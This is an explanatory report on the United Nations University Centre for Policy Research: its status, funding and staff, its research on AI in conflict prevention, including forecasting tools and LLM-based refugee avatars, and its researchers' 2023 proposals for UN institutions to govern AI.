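# The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research and the global governance of AI

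## What is UNU-CPR, and what is its part in UN work on AI?

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR, or "the centre") is a think tank inside the United Nations, with headquarters in New York and a second office in Geneva. Its researchers work on armed conflict, development, migration and the reform of international institutions, and since 2018 they have also written on artificial intelligence. They publish papers on AI under the centre's name, but some have also worked for UN advisory groups whose reports came out under other names. Judging the centre's influence requires looking at both kinds of work.

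### The university and the centre

UNU-CPR is part of the United Nations University (UNU), a network of research institutes that has little in common with an ordinary university. UNU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13 institutes in 12 countries and 678 personnel, but only 366 postgraduate students, at the end of 2025. UN Secretary-General U Thant proposed the university in 1969. The General Assembly adopted UNU's charter in December 1973, and academic work began in 1975. According to UNU, Japan made the start possible by offering a headquarters in Tokyo and $100 million for an endowment. The Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, heads UNU and holds the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General.

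UNU set up the centre in Tokyo in 2014. The centre took its present form in July 2018, when UNU merged the Tokyo policy staff with its existing New York office. In its strategy for 2019–2021, UNU-CPR argued that problems like migration and new technology involve companies and NGOs as well as governments, that treaties between states often suit such problems badly, and that a think tank serving no single UN department can bring the parties together. UNU-CPR already counted AI in that strategy among the forces that might change economic and political rules.

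James Cockayne, who had led UNU's New York office for six years, directed the centre until 30 June 2020. David Passarelli, until then UNU's Executive Officer, took over the next day, as UNU-CPR announced in *New Leadership at United Nations University Centre for Policy Research in Mid-2020*. He is still the director. UNU-CPR opened its Geneva office in June 2022 and credited the Swiss government for its support.

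Two other parts of UNU work on AI, and readers easily mistake them for the centre. UNU Macau describes itself in *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development* as an institute for research and training on digital technology that has operated since 1992. UNU and the Italian government agreed in December 2025 to establish an institute on big data and AI in Bologna (UNU, 2025). It could start work in the second half of 2026 if Italy's parliament ratified the agreements.

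### Independence inside the UN

The centre has called itself "an independent think tank within the UN system", and its Policy Commons directory entry, *United Nations University Centre for Policy Research*, repeats the phrase.

UNU's independence has a legal basis in its charter. Under Article II, UNU chooses its own subjects and research methods, has freedom of expression and decides how to spend its money. Article XI makes it an autonomous organ of the General Assembly, and Article VIII extends academic freedom to individual researchers. A researcher at the centre should therefore be able to criticise a UN agency or a government in print without asking for its approval.

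The centre is nonetheless a UN body with close ties to the rest of the UN. The Secretary-General appoints UNU's Rector and sits on the Council that approves UNU's budget and work programme. He and the head of UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) jointly choose the Council's 12 appointed members. These ties give the centre access that an outside think tank would not have. Passarelli, for instance, represents UNU on the High-Level Committee on Programmes, where UN organisations coordinate their policies, according to the Doha Forum's *Dr. David Passarelli*.

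UNU-CPR's *Strategic Priorities 2022-2026* (2024) describes the centre as "demand-driven" in some respects, because it responds to needs that UN leaders and member states identify. The document also ties the centre's priorities to the Secretary-General's programme for modernising the UN. So the centre seems to have more freedom over its conclusions than over its choice of topics. This probably matters for its work on AI, because researchers who take many of their questions from UN leaders are more likely to ask what role the UN should have in governing AI than whether it should have one.

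The charter confines UNU to research, postgraduate training and spreading knowledge. UNU cannot make rules and has no vote in any UN body. The centre can publish a proposal for a new international AI agency, invite diplomats to discuss it and brief officials who might take it up, but it cannot bind states and does not speak for the UN. Its recommendations become UN policy only if a body with the authority to decide adopts them.

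### Money

UNU receives nothing from the UN's regular budget, which member states pay for through compulsory dues. It lives on voluntary contributions and on the income from its endowment, as UNU's *Budget and Finance* confirms. For the centre, UNU (2025) planned a budget of $6.64 million for 2026 and 2027 together. (In the accounts the centre falls under "UNU Centre", which is the name of the university's headquarters organisation and not another name for UNU-CPR.)

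| Source of income, 2026–2027 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Share of the endowment income | 3.00 |
| Project fundraising | 1.74 |
| Surplus from earlier years | 1.73 |
| Recovered costs | 0.17 |

The endowment money helps the centre's independence because it doesn't depend on a donor approving of the next paper. But the centre has no endowment of its own. Its share comes from the headquarters' endowment, so it depends on UNU's leadership instead. UNU describes the surplus as bridging an interim funding gap. The planned figures are also deliberately low, because UNU counts only confirmed funding. Across the whole university, outside funding has exceeded estimates by 36 to 56 per cent in every two-year budget since 2018.

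The plan divides the centre's research into three programmes, and AI belongs to the smallest, "Anticipatory Action and Innovation". That programme has three personnel and $222,000 for the two years, compared with $471,000 for conflict prevention and just over $1 million for equitable development. The three sums add up to exactly the amount the centre expected from project fundraising, which suggests that grants pay for the research programmes while core funds pay for most of the salaries and the offices. $222,000 would not be enough to employ three researchers in New York for two years. The programme also covers forecasting and work on future generations, so not all of its money goes to AI.

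P4NE, one of the centre's funders, reports in *United Nations University Centre for Policy Research* that it gave the centre $200,000 for 2025–2027 to build a database on long-term governance and a method for assessing how policies affect later generations. UNU's published list of donors covers the whole university, so it does not show who paid for a given AI paper.

### What its publications are

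The centre has published working papers, policy briefs, reports and many blog posts on AI, which UNU collects on its *Governance of AI* page. None of them is an official UN position, and the centre's reports carry a disclaimer that the views in them are the authors' own. Some also carry more weight than others. A working paper is an early version of an argument, published for discussion, and has not been through peer review, the checking by outside specialists that academic journals require. UNU counts the two kinds of work separately, and for 2025 it listed 553 articles in peer-reviewed journals and 183 working and discussion papers.

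The labels are also inconsistent. *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention*, from January 2024, appears on that page as both a "report" and a "discussion paper". Who wrote a piece and what evidence they had matter more than its label. It is also fairer to attribute a proposal to the particular researchers who made it than to "the UN", a mistake that the university's name and logo make easy.

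### Who has led the AI work

The AI work began under Cockayne. In 2018 and 2019 he and Eleonore Pauwels, a researcher on emerging technologies, built an online platform for essays on AI and global governance, and Pauwels wrote the centre's main early papers on AI and conflict.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Eduardo Albrecht were the main figures in the next phase. Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist, headed Anticipatory Action and Innovation. Albrecht, a Senior Fellow, has worked on subjects including the use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in humanitarian aid, and UNU-CPR was promoting his comments on this in June 2025. During these years the centre turned to which international institutions should govern AI, publishing two working papers in September 2023 and a policy brief in October.

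In 2024 Fournier-Tombs was also research lead for the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to NYU, where she teaches. That makes her the most direct personal link between the centre's papers and the UN's recommendations on AI. The link is hard to interpret, though, because a research lead on such a body works for its members and has to write what they can agree on.

She has since left the UN, and the Carnegie Council's *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs* page now lists her UN posts as former ones. In January 2026 New York State named her its chief AI officer, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer*. Her job is to lead the state's own use of AI. The centre lost the head of its AI work half a year before governments first met for the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

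Emrys Schoemaker now leads the work. He came from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where he ran a digital governance laboratory, after 13 years at Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm. UNU-CPR announced his arrival together with that of two visiting fellows in Geneva who work in related fields. P.T. Nhean, who directs biosecurity work at AI Safety Asia, studies how AI affects biological risks, and Morshed Mannan of the University of Edinburgh studies data governance.

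### The current programme

Schoemaker's programme, Digital and Frontier Technologies, covers more than AI. UNU-CPR's page for the programme also lists data governance, digital infrastructure, quantum computing, space technology and biotechnology. The researchers ask who controls critical infrastructure, how governments manage the security risks and who gets left out. They also aim to continuously track the rules that countries and organisations are making, so that UN staff and member states can work from the same evidence.

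The 2026 output reflects that breadth. In January UNU published a report on robotics, AI for mapping and communications networks. The centre's June policy brief covered the prospect that quantum computers will break today's encryption, and its August brief covered disinformation and trust in public institutions. The centre has addressed AI governance in the narrower sense mostly in shorter pieces, including a feature on the UN's dialogue on AI in July and a September blog post, which UNU-CPR headlined with a warning that a coming UN review could sideline the Global South. The most recent policy brief on the programme's page about the overall design of AI governance dates from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

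A larger and less visible part of the centre's work is supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises him on developments across the sciences. The centre acts as the board's secretariat and research lead, in partnership with the Secretary-General's executive office. Its staff write short briefs on scientific topics before international negotiations and pass new findings on to UN leaders and the resident coordinators, the senior UN officials in individual countries. In 2025 they produced briefs on frontier technologies and on extracting resources from the seabed. They also organised a retreat for the board and the Secretary-General, which ended in a joint statement on open science.

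The board advises the Secretary-General, and the centre prepares material for it. UNU's annual report overstates the centre's role when it says that the centre "advises the UN Secretary-General on frontier technology governance". The position is still useful, since whoever drafts a brief has some influence over which questions reach the UN's leadership. But the scientists and the Secretary-General's office also have a say in the process, so the briefs are poor evidence of what the centre's own researchers would recommend.

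### The UN processes, in order

These are the steps in UN decision-making to which the centre's AI work relates:

- 2021: The Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming international cooperation, which led to the Summit of the Future.
- 2023: The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Multilateralism Board) published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*.
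- October 2023: The Secretary-General formed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the AI Advisory Body), which issued its final report in September 2024.
- September 2024: At the Summit of the Future, member states adopted the Pact for the Future and, annexed to it, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI.
- August 2025: The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), which assesses evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a recurring meeting of states and other participants. It adopted the resolution, A/RES/79/325, on 26 August, according to the blog post *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025).
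- July 2026: The Global Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva.
- 2027: The UN is due to review the Global Digital Compact.

The Multilateralism Board and the AI Advisory Body are easy to confuse because both were "high-level advisory" groups that reported to the same Secretary-General within about a year and a half of each other. The Multilateralism Board covered the whole international system, not only AI as the AI Advisory Body did. Mixing them up leads to mistakes about the centre, because its people held different posts in each. Passarelli led the Multilateralism Board's secretariat, the staff who organised its work, in 2022 and 2023, as ACUNS states in *David Passarelli*. Fournier-Tombs was research lead for the AI Advisory Body. The Scientific Advisory Board, which the centre supports, is also separate from the Scientific Panel that the General Assembly created in 2025.

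## What has the centre said about AI, conflict and prevention?

UNU-CPR began publishing on AI and security in October 2018 with a website for essays. Its researchers first wrote about the broad danger of combining AI with other technologies. From 2023 they studied narrower subjects: disinformation in three African countries, software that forecasts conflict, and chatbots that play refugees and fighters. The later studies are easier to check, and some of their claims are weaker than they look.

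### The 2018 platform

The website was the AI and Global Governance platform. Cockayne and Pauwels (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, traced it to the Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies, which had given UNU a mandate in this area. They wanted contributions from company laboratories, academics, officials and people who use AI in humanitarian work. UNU-CPR grouped the essays under three themes: AI's effect on the balance of power between states and how international institutions respond; the rules that might limit AI's harms and spread its benefits; and scenarios for how those who design, pay for, use and regulate AI will get along.

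The founders, Cockayne and Pauwels, argued that AI would affect how far citizens trust institutions and states trust each other, whether it concentrated control over information in a few hands or spread it to many people. They also saw signs of an arms race, since at least four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had put AI at the centre of their strategies. They didn't name the four or explain what would count as an arms race, so this is hard to test. Their launch essay also asked what role, "if any", a system built around states should have in governing AI. This is a more open question than one might expect from a UN body, but the essay doesn't answer it.

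### AI convergence

An essay in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), gives a fuller version of the argument and presents the platform as part of the response. It is about AI convergence, Pauwels's term for combining AI with other technologies such as biotechnology, cyber tools and robotics.

The centre's reasoning starts from AI's ability to find patterns in large amounts of data. Genetics, brain research, cameras and phones all produce such data, and an algorithm can do more with several kinds combined than with any one alone. The same deep-learning methods that detect eye disease in rural India can search genetic data for signs of cancer. Most of these tools are "dual-use", meaning they can serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes. Software that reads a student's emotions might improve teaching, but it might also help a government watch its citizens.

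According to the United Nations essay, the tools are increasingly decentralised and beyond state control, so developers, users and hackers share responsibility for what happens. This is a problem for the UN because its treaties bind governments, and even if every government complied, a small group could still use software that anyone can obtain.

But the same essay says that the private sector owns the necessary data "almost exclusively" and that powerful states are racing to collect more. Both claims can be true if a few actors build the systems and many use them, but they call for different policies. If the danger lies in building a system, a handful of companies and governments need regulating, whereas if it lies in using one, the UN needs ways to spot misuse by people it has never heard of. The essay proposes forecasting, norms, monitoring and a forum for technology companies, without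 choosing between the two approaches.

In its forged-video scenario, software learns to imitate a person's voice and face. On the eve of an election, someone releases a video that appears to show officials laundering money, or one that warns of an epidemic that doesn't exist. Other software analyses what different groups of voters feel and believe, and directs the video to those most likely to react. People panic or reject the election result. If the forgery concerns a cyberattack, another state might respond to an attack that never happened. Even when a forgery is exposed, citizens and governments trying to judge each other's intentions have less reason to believe genuine recordings.

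How good a forecast was this? Forgeries were already circulating at a low level in 2018, as the essay acknowledges, so the first steps extended a visible trend. The last step, from a forged video to an international crisis, matters most to the UN and has the least behind it, because the essay gives no case of it. The part about reading emotions also went too far. Pauwels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, wrote that recognising emotions from faces and voices "lacks scientific validity", although companies already sold it for hiring and policing. People may therefore suffer more from false readings than from accurate ones. (The Global Center on Cooperative Security, an organisation outside the UN, published that paper, so it doesn't count as UNU-CPR's work.)

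### Pauwels's report and the observatory

The centre's main publication on convergence is Pauwels's 76-page report, *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*. The UN's library dates it to 29 April 2019. The university's website gives 3 January 2019, but this looks like a default, since the site also gives 3 January for a later paper that is itself dated June.

Pauwels treated convergence as part of the UN's prevention agenda, its effort to stop crises before they start. She expected states in the Global South to be the first targets of the new kinds of conflict. A country that can't build or secure its own systems may lose its data, and the money to be made from it, to foreign companies and governments. It may also weaken its whole region's defences. The *UN Chronicle* essay calls the extreme form of this "cyber-colonization", in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand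 and perhaps control other countries' populations. Pauwels proposed that states share data, talent, technology and security practices with poorer countries on terms that benefit both.

The concern about inequality is reasonable, but "cyber-colonization" is too vague to check. Nobody has said how much foreign control over a country's data would amount to colonisation, so almost any large foreign technology contract could confirm the warning and nothing could refute it. Her expectation that people who feel useless in an automated economy will lose trust in one another is also too vague. She might be right, but to check, readers would need to know which people she means, over what period, and compared with what.

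Her main proposal was a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene companies, governments and other groups, which would all use the same method for thinking about the future. They would write scenarios, identify who is involved as technologies combine, and work out how the UN could use the technologies for prevention. The proposal follows from the diagnosis that knowledge about convergence is scattered across laboratories and companies, so the UN can't anticipate risks by asking only its member states. But the proposal, at least in UNU-CPR's summary, gives companies no reason to reveal what they know about their own products, and the *UN Chronicle* essay had warned that corporations might see little value in working through the UN.

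There is no sign that the UN built the observatory, though it has since done other foresight work. *Our Common Agenda* proposed a Futures Laboratory in 2021, and the Secretary-General's office has overseen a global risk report. The report drew on answers from more than 1,100 people and organisations in 136 countries, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Respondents put harm from AI among the important risks for which the world is least prepared. The report resembles part of what Pauwels wanted, though nothing shows that her proposal led to it. It covers every kind of risk and relies on a survey, whereas she proposed a standing network that would build scenarios.

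### Disinformation in three African countries

In 2023 the centre returned to the subject of false information. With Interpeace, a peacebuilding organisation, it studied how AI-driven disinformation on social media affects conflict in Ivory Coast, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Researchers in each country took part, and UNU-CPR describes the project as the first phase of a feasibility study. The project aimed to draft AI policies that are "conflict-sensitive", meaning that they take account of tensions already present in a society.

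The centre issued a policy brief on the subject in September 2023. The full report, Interpeace's *Disinformation and Peacebuilding in Sub-Saharan Africa*, followed in February 2024. It starts from the concern that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, is contributing to disinformation campaigns, cyber threats and hate speech against women and minorities. The partners concluded that governments urgently need to regulate AI.

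By then, five years after the platform opened, AI-assisted propaganda was no longer hypothetical, and local researchers could study it. To that extent the 2018 warning has held up. But three country cases can't show how much violence AI adds, because rumours and incitement spread on social media before generative AI existed. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing similar disputes with and without AI-made material, or following particular forgeries from their release to what people did next. If most of the damage comes from how platforms distribute posts, rules about AI models won't address it. The centre's August 2026 brief took up the other half of the 2018 argument, trust in institutions.

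### Can software forecast conflict?

In a 2020 paper, Pauwels wrote that the UN's prevention staff had more data than they could handle. She thought this would tempt them to use automation, first to monitor how individuals and groups behave and then to predict what they will do. She worried that the UN would come to depend on private companies for both.

*Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023) looked at how far the use of these tools had gone. The paper is from June 2023, though UNU's website lists it under January 2024. Albrecht reviewed documents and existing research and did not run any of the tools.

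| Tool | Who made or uses it | What it did in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | UN peace operations | Logged incidents and events |
| Qatalog | UN Global Pulse | Scanned radio talk shows and Twitter in 39 languages |
| Sparrow | UN political affairs department | Separated bots from real political speech on Twitter |
| ViEWS | Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo | Forecast deadly political violence in Africa up to three years ahead |
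| Conflict Forecast | Academic researchers | Forecast internal armed conflict in 180 countries up to a year ahead |
| Conflict Pulse | ACLED, a conflict data project | Forecast whether an armed actor's activity would rise from the previous week |

The UN's own tools in this list monitored the present and the past, while academics made the forecasts. So three years later, these tools still lacked the automation that Pauwels had expected. There was more evidence for her worry about private suppliers, as parts of the UN's peace departments were using Dataminr and Predata, commercial products whose makers advertised early warning of conflict. Albrecht doubted that these products were useful in the field, because people in war zones are often offline and few such tools can predict the location of violence precisely enough for peacekeepers to act.

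Bad categories can also make a forecast unreliable. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, UN staff simplified a data form by merging many separate local militias, known as Mayi-Mayi groups, into one entry. A model trained on those records could link unrelated groups. Turning SAGE into a forecasting tool would also put people at physical risk, since armed groups may attack anyone they suspect of informing the UN.

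Albrecht's ethical argument rests on three gaps. The "prediction gap", an idea from the researcher Rainer Mühlhoff, is that a forecast about one group is based mostly on data about other people, yet that group is put under extra surveillance. The temporal gap is that the disadvantages of acting on a forecast are real and immediate, while the benefits are hypothetical. The uncertainty gap, as Albrecht describes it, is that models treat human actions as the product of external causes and leave little room for free choice. The first two are serious objections. The third is weaker because Albrecht describes ViEWS as producing probabilities, and a forecast that violence has a 30 per cent chance of breaking out doesn't assume that anything is predetermined.

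The larger problem is accuracy. Albrecht concludes that academic collaboration "has yielded tools that can accurately predict conflict" but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. A single percentage would not be enough to judge them. ViEWS, for example, divides Africa into squares of 55 by 55 kilometres. If violence occurred in 10 of 1,000 squares in a given month, a model that forecast peace everywhere would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless. Judging a model requires knowing how many outbreaks it catches and how many false alarms it raises, with separate figures for new conflicts, because it is much easier to predict that a war will continue than that one will start.

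Albrecht recommends a precautionary approach, under which the UN would test models in a controlled setting, such as its Futures Lab, before approving them for wider use, much as regulators do with medicines. This is the best part of the paper, and the tests would produce the missing figures. But Albrecht doesn't set a standard for the models to meet, as there is for medicines. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding* raises a further difficulty, which is that forecasts can change what they predict. People who hear that war is coming may flee and raise tensions, and a warning that leads to successful mediation will look like a mistake afterwards. A fair test would have to use past data or keep the forecasts from anyone who might act on them.

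UN bodies are already using AI without waiting for a common approval process. *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (UNHCR, July 2026) lists forecasting displacement among the UN refugee agency's current uses of AI. This supports Albrecht's expectation that prediction would become more central to the UN's work, though it doesn't show whether the forecasts are good.

### The simulated refugee

The centre's most disputed AI project tried to represent people whom aid workers can't easily reach. In May 2025, *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht 2025) introduced two talking avatars. "Ask Amina" plays a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla" plays a fighter from the Rapid Support Forces, one of the armed groups in Sudan's war. Aid workers would question Amina about needs and opinions, and mediators would practise negotiating with Abdalla. Albrecht also had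 the avatars talk to each other to test simulated dialogue between communities.

Each avatar uses a large language model that searches a store of documents before it answers. Albrecht calls the AI agent that builds this store an "anthropologist agent" because it finds research about a population, collects material that the population has produced, organises both and keeps them up to date. The case for the method is that surveys are slow and sometimes dangerous, untrained interpreters lose meaning, and refugees may say what they think will bring them aid.

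Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in Amina's document store, covering nutrition, aid to refugees and the conflict in Sudan, and compared the answers with those of real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. The only evaluation of Abdalla was a qualitative reading of a sample negotiation.

The 80 per cent figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. With only 20 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The figure also means little without scores from an ordinary chatbot or an experienced aid worker on the same questions. Two weeks later, Albrecht (2025) wrote in a blog post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, that the questions were "not included in her training data". The working paper claims only that the surveys were outside the agent's document store, and the underlying language model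 could still have been trained on them.

Amina can be tested only on questions that somebody has already put to refugees, but she would mainly be used where nobody can ask them, so even a perfect score would not show that her answers there are right. She also gives only one point of view, although people in a camp disagree. Albrecht cites a 2024 study by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that language models vary their answers too little and match particular social groups poorly. An agency that planned food or health care around the typical answer could miss people with unusual needs.

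The centre presented the avatars at a workshop in 2025, where many participants disliked the idea. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their stories. Others feared that the avatars would reinforce bias or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering", and pointed out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". In *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, 404 Media noted the irony that the UN itself counts dehumanisation among the main problems refugees face.

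Albrecht replied that companies will develop such tools anyway, and that humanitarian organisations can shape them only by engaging early. The avatars should complement contact with real people, not replace it, and the communities they portray should have the power to approve, change or reject them. Participants had also thought the avatars could help aid workers notice their own prejudices before meeting refugees, a use that would need far less accuracy than a survey.

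This answers part of the objection. But the working paper went further than the reply, stating that "in some scenarios they can be used instead of older methods", for example where the risk is high. Nobody could check the answers in those situations. The pressure to substitute avatars for older methods is also strong, because questioning an avatar again costs almost nothing and aid budgets are short, as Albrecht acknowledges.

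Communities also have less control in practice than promised. Albrecht wrote that refugee-led organisations from Darfur should review and approve a persona like Amina, which suggests that none had done so when the centre put her online for anyone to question. United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists six workshop speakers, who came from the UN, the US military, Meta and humanitarian work, and identifies none of them as a representative of a refugee organisation.

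## Which international institutions for AI did its researchers favour, and why?

In September 2023 the centre's researchers proposed two different roles for the UN in governing AI. Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023), in *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the UN to lead a worldwide system of rules and described the parts governments could use to build it. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, thought the UN was badly equipped to regulate the most advanced models and wanted it to build agreement on norms instead. Neither plan gave the UN the power to inspect or punish AI companies.

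The papers have a common origin. In July 2023 the centre held a workshop to develop the Multilateralism Board's call for a "global architecture" for AI. UNU-CPR's *Global Architecture of AI* lists Hausenloy and Dennis's paper among the materials for it, along with a shorter one by Valère Ndior, a law professor at the University of Brest who also co-wrote the Fournier-Tombs paper. (The centre's website dates the paper by Fournier-Tombs and colleagues to 17 October, so it is the same document as the October policy brief.)

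### The case for UN leadership

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues argue that because AI's risks cross borders, states "cannot regulate independently", and that without a coordinator, national and regional rules will overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They also argue that AI affects the UN's existing work on development, human rights and peace. They cite *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), in which Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with 134 of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 59. They argue that if the UN stays out of AI governance, unregulated AI may undo its work in these areas.

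This is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the UN should lead. States can also regulate on their own to some extent, as the European Union was already doing with its draft AI law. A better reason for the UN to lead is its membership. The G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, can agree on rules faster, but most countries belong to neither. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, even Nabil, who opposes a global AI agency, thinks the UN can offer developing countries a voice they lack in other forums.

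### Thirteen building blocks

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues want the system to cover three types of norm. Ethical norms define what AI ought to respect, legal norms attach consequences to violations, and technical norms guide engineers, for instance on training data that represents only some groups. They treat ethics as the foundation for the other two, and would base a treaty on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, which all 193 of its member states adopted in 2021.

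That foundation is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that by early 2023 fewer than a quarter of those states had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. They also point out that every G20 member supports "fairness" in AI, though the EU takes this to require bans on facial recognition while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. Governments that gave up nothing by signing a vague text may not accept a treaty that makes the same words legally binding.

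For the structure, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues took apart three existing bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. They arrived at 13 building blocks, which fall into four groups:

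- Rules: a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general duties, and more detailed standards and protocols that states can revise often.
- Knowledge: scientists, regular assessments and a technical commission.
- Decisions: an assembly of all member states, a smaller governing council, a secretariat, and invited companies and civil society groups that can speak but not vote.
- Implementation: regional commissions, help for countries that lack skills or equipment, and links to other UN agencies and to human rights bodies.

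The authors don't insist on a new organisation, and governments could use some of the blocks without the rest.

Suppose, for example, that scientists report in a yearly assessment that freely downloadable models have begun to give useful help with biological weapons. A working group of the technical commission drafts a rule requiring developers to test for this before release. Companies and civil society groups comment on the draft, the governing council approves it, and the assembly votes on it at its next meeting, which could be up to three years away. The regional commissions then help governments write the rule into national law, and the training programme prepares officials to apply it.

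Suppose a company skips the test and its government, which wants a strong AI industry, ignores this. The human rights mechanism might receive a complaint, but its role is to advise and monitor. The convention might oblige the government to report on its progress, but the government could report that all is well. None of the 13 blocks would send an inspector to the company, fine it or shut it out of other countries' markets. The lack of inspections is surprising, because the researchers used the IAEA as a source and it is best known for inspections. Aviation also has a partial remedy, since ICAO audits governments and its members should all close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules.

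### Ndior on regions and enforcement

In *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture*, Ndior (2023) accepts that an enforcement mechanism is the surest way to regulate AI. He favours leaving it out because he thinks it is also the most likely to meet resistance, and states might even refuse to take part. Periodic reporting by states and companies is easier to agree on. He therefore prefers a forum to a full international organisation, and supports the Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitization that the Multilateralism Board had proposed. It would need statutes but no founding treaty, and would cover digital technology in general.

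Ndior also worries about fragmentation. International bodies define AI differently. Some regulate products that contain AI, such as driverless cars, and others regulate AI itself. Some offer users guarantees, while others only encourage good practice. Regional organisations like the African Union and the Council of Europe add their own rules, which Ndior considers legitimate because regions differ in values and interests. He warns that if a global body leaves out the Global South, states will fall back on regional rules or set up rival forums. He wants the UN to consult regional bodies from the start and to work through national regulators, who are closer to the companies.

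His trade-off between enforcement and participation is plausible, but he doesn't discuss its drawback. Reporting works best on governments that care about their reputation and already have roughly the right policies. A state that joins only because nobody will check on it adds to the membership without making AI safer.

### Four decisions left to governments

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues end with four questions for the AI Advisory Body, which had not yet met. On speed, they argue that flexible rules need not be vague and voluntary. They borrow the idea of short working cycles from "agile" software development, and would keep the treaty stable while working groups revise the standards under it. Assessments would appear at least once a year, whereas the IPCC's appear every six or seven years. They also suggest that the system might have to move beyond consensus, so that one state could not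 block the rest.

The researchers want companies to participate because they lead the development of the technology, but not to vote, because they aren't accountable to citizens. They propose quotas to keep the consultations diverse. To support interoperability, the UN's regional commissions would pass global standards on to countries and report local concerns back, so that companies don't face contradictory demands.

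The researchers leave the system's scope the most open. Governments would have to decide whether it covers military AI and which uses count as high-risk. The researchers mention separate but overlapping bodies for civilian and military AI as one option. This would be hard to run because a hospital and an army can use the same model, so the bodies would have to divide responsibility by use rather than by model. The choice of scope also affects the rest of the design, since governments are least likely to accept outside scrutiny of their weapons.

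### Four models for an AI institution

Hausenloy and Dennis focused more narrowly on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They compared the three institutions above and CERN, the European physics laboratory, all of which politicians and researchers had proposed as templates.

| Model | Strengths they found | Failings they found |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear inspection) | Proven verification; inspectors might track AI chips somewhat as they track uranium | No agreed standard to check AI against; few qualified auditors; too slow; deals with states, not companies |
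| CERN (shared research) | Pools money and talent; could advance safety research | Not a regulator; companies have little reason to join; may take safety researchers from other work |
| ICAO (aviation standards) | Treaty authority; leaves enforcement to national regulators | A treaty looks out of reach; about two years per standard; regulates finished aircraft, while AI's risks begin in development |
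| IPCC (scientific assessment) | Builds consensus; credible with China and developing countries; costs about $6 million a year | Cannot enforce anything; slow; governments can water down findings; companies withhold data |

The researchers judged the IPCC the most promising model for a first step and proposed a scaled-down version of it. This follows from their view of the IAEA. An inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and in 2023 nobody agreed on what a safe model was or how to test for one. A panel of scientists could help create that agreement, and states could set up the panel without a treaty.

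Hausenloy and Dennis also doubted that the UN could do technical work. Only 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology, and a UN regulator would have to compete with governments for a very small pool of AI safety experts. They therefore wanted the UN to rely on its moral authority and its ability to bring countries together.

A panel is not as cheap as it looks, because the IPCC's budget doesn't pay for the working time of the thousands of scientists who contribute. Hausenloy and Dennis also never specify who would sit on their smaller panel, how often it would report or how it would get information from companies, though they name secrecy as one of the model's main problems.

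### Ostrom's eight steps

Hausenloy and Dennis based their recommendations on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities share resources such as fisheries without ruining them. Such resources are at risk of a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user gains by taking a little more until nothing is left. Hausenloy and Dennis argue that in AI the shared resource is society's capacity to benefit from the technology "without tipping into disaster". Institutions can adapt only so fast, so a developer who rushes ahead uses up some of that capacity. A developer who slows down alone loses ground to competitors without protecting anyone.

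The first three of their eight steps are to define the resource, fit rules to local conditions and let those affected help write them. The UN would hold consultations around the world on how much risk is acceptable, and press the United States and China to work together on safety. The next two steps are monitoring and sanctions, for which the UN would promote common technical standards and draft model laws. These laws might include fines tied to revenue, bans on illegal services and limits on chip exports to repeat offenders. National governments would handle enforcement. The last three steps are cheap ways to settle disputes, legitimacy in the eyes of the companies, and cooperation at several levels, from small groups of states to the whole UN.

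Ostrom's framework is a good checklist because it makes Hausenloy and Dennis ask who will monitor and who will punish. But her examples were mostly communities whose members could watch one another, such as fishermen who could see their neighbours' boats. A company can train an AI model in private, and the harm may fall on another continent. Hausenloy and Dennis define the community with a stake in AI as all present and future generations, most of whom can't do any monitoring.

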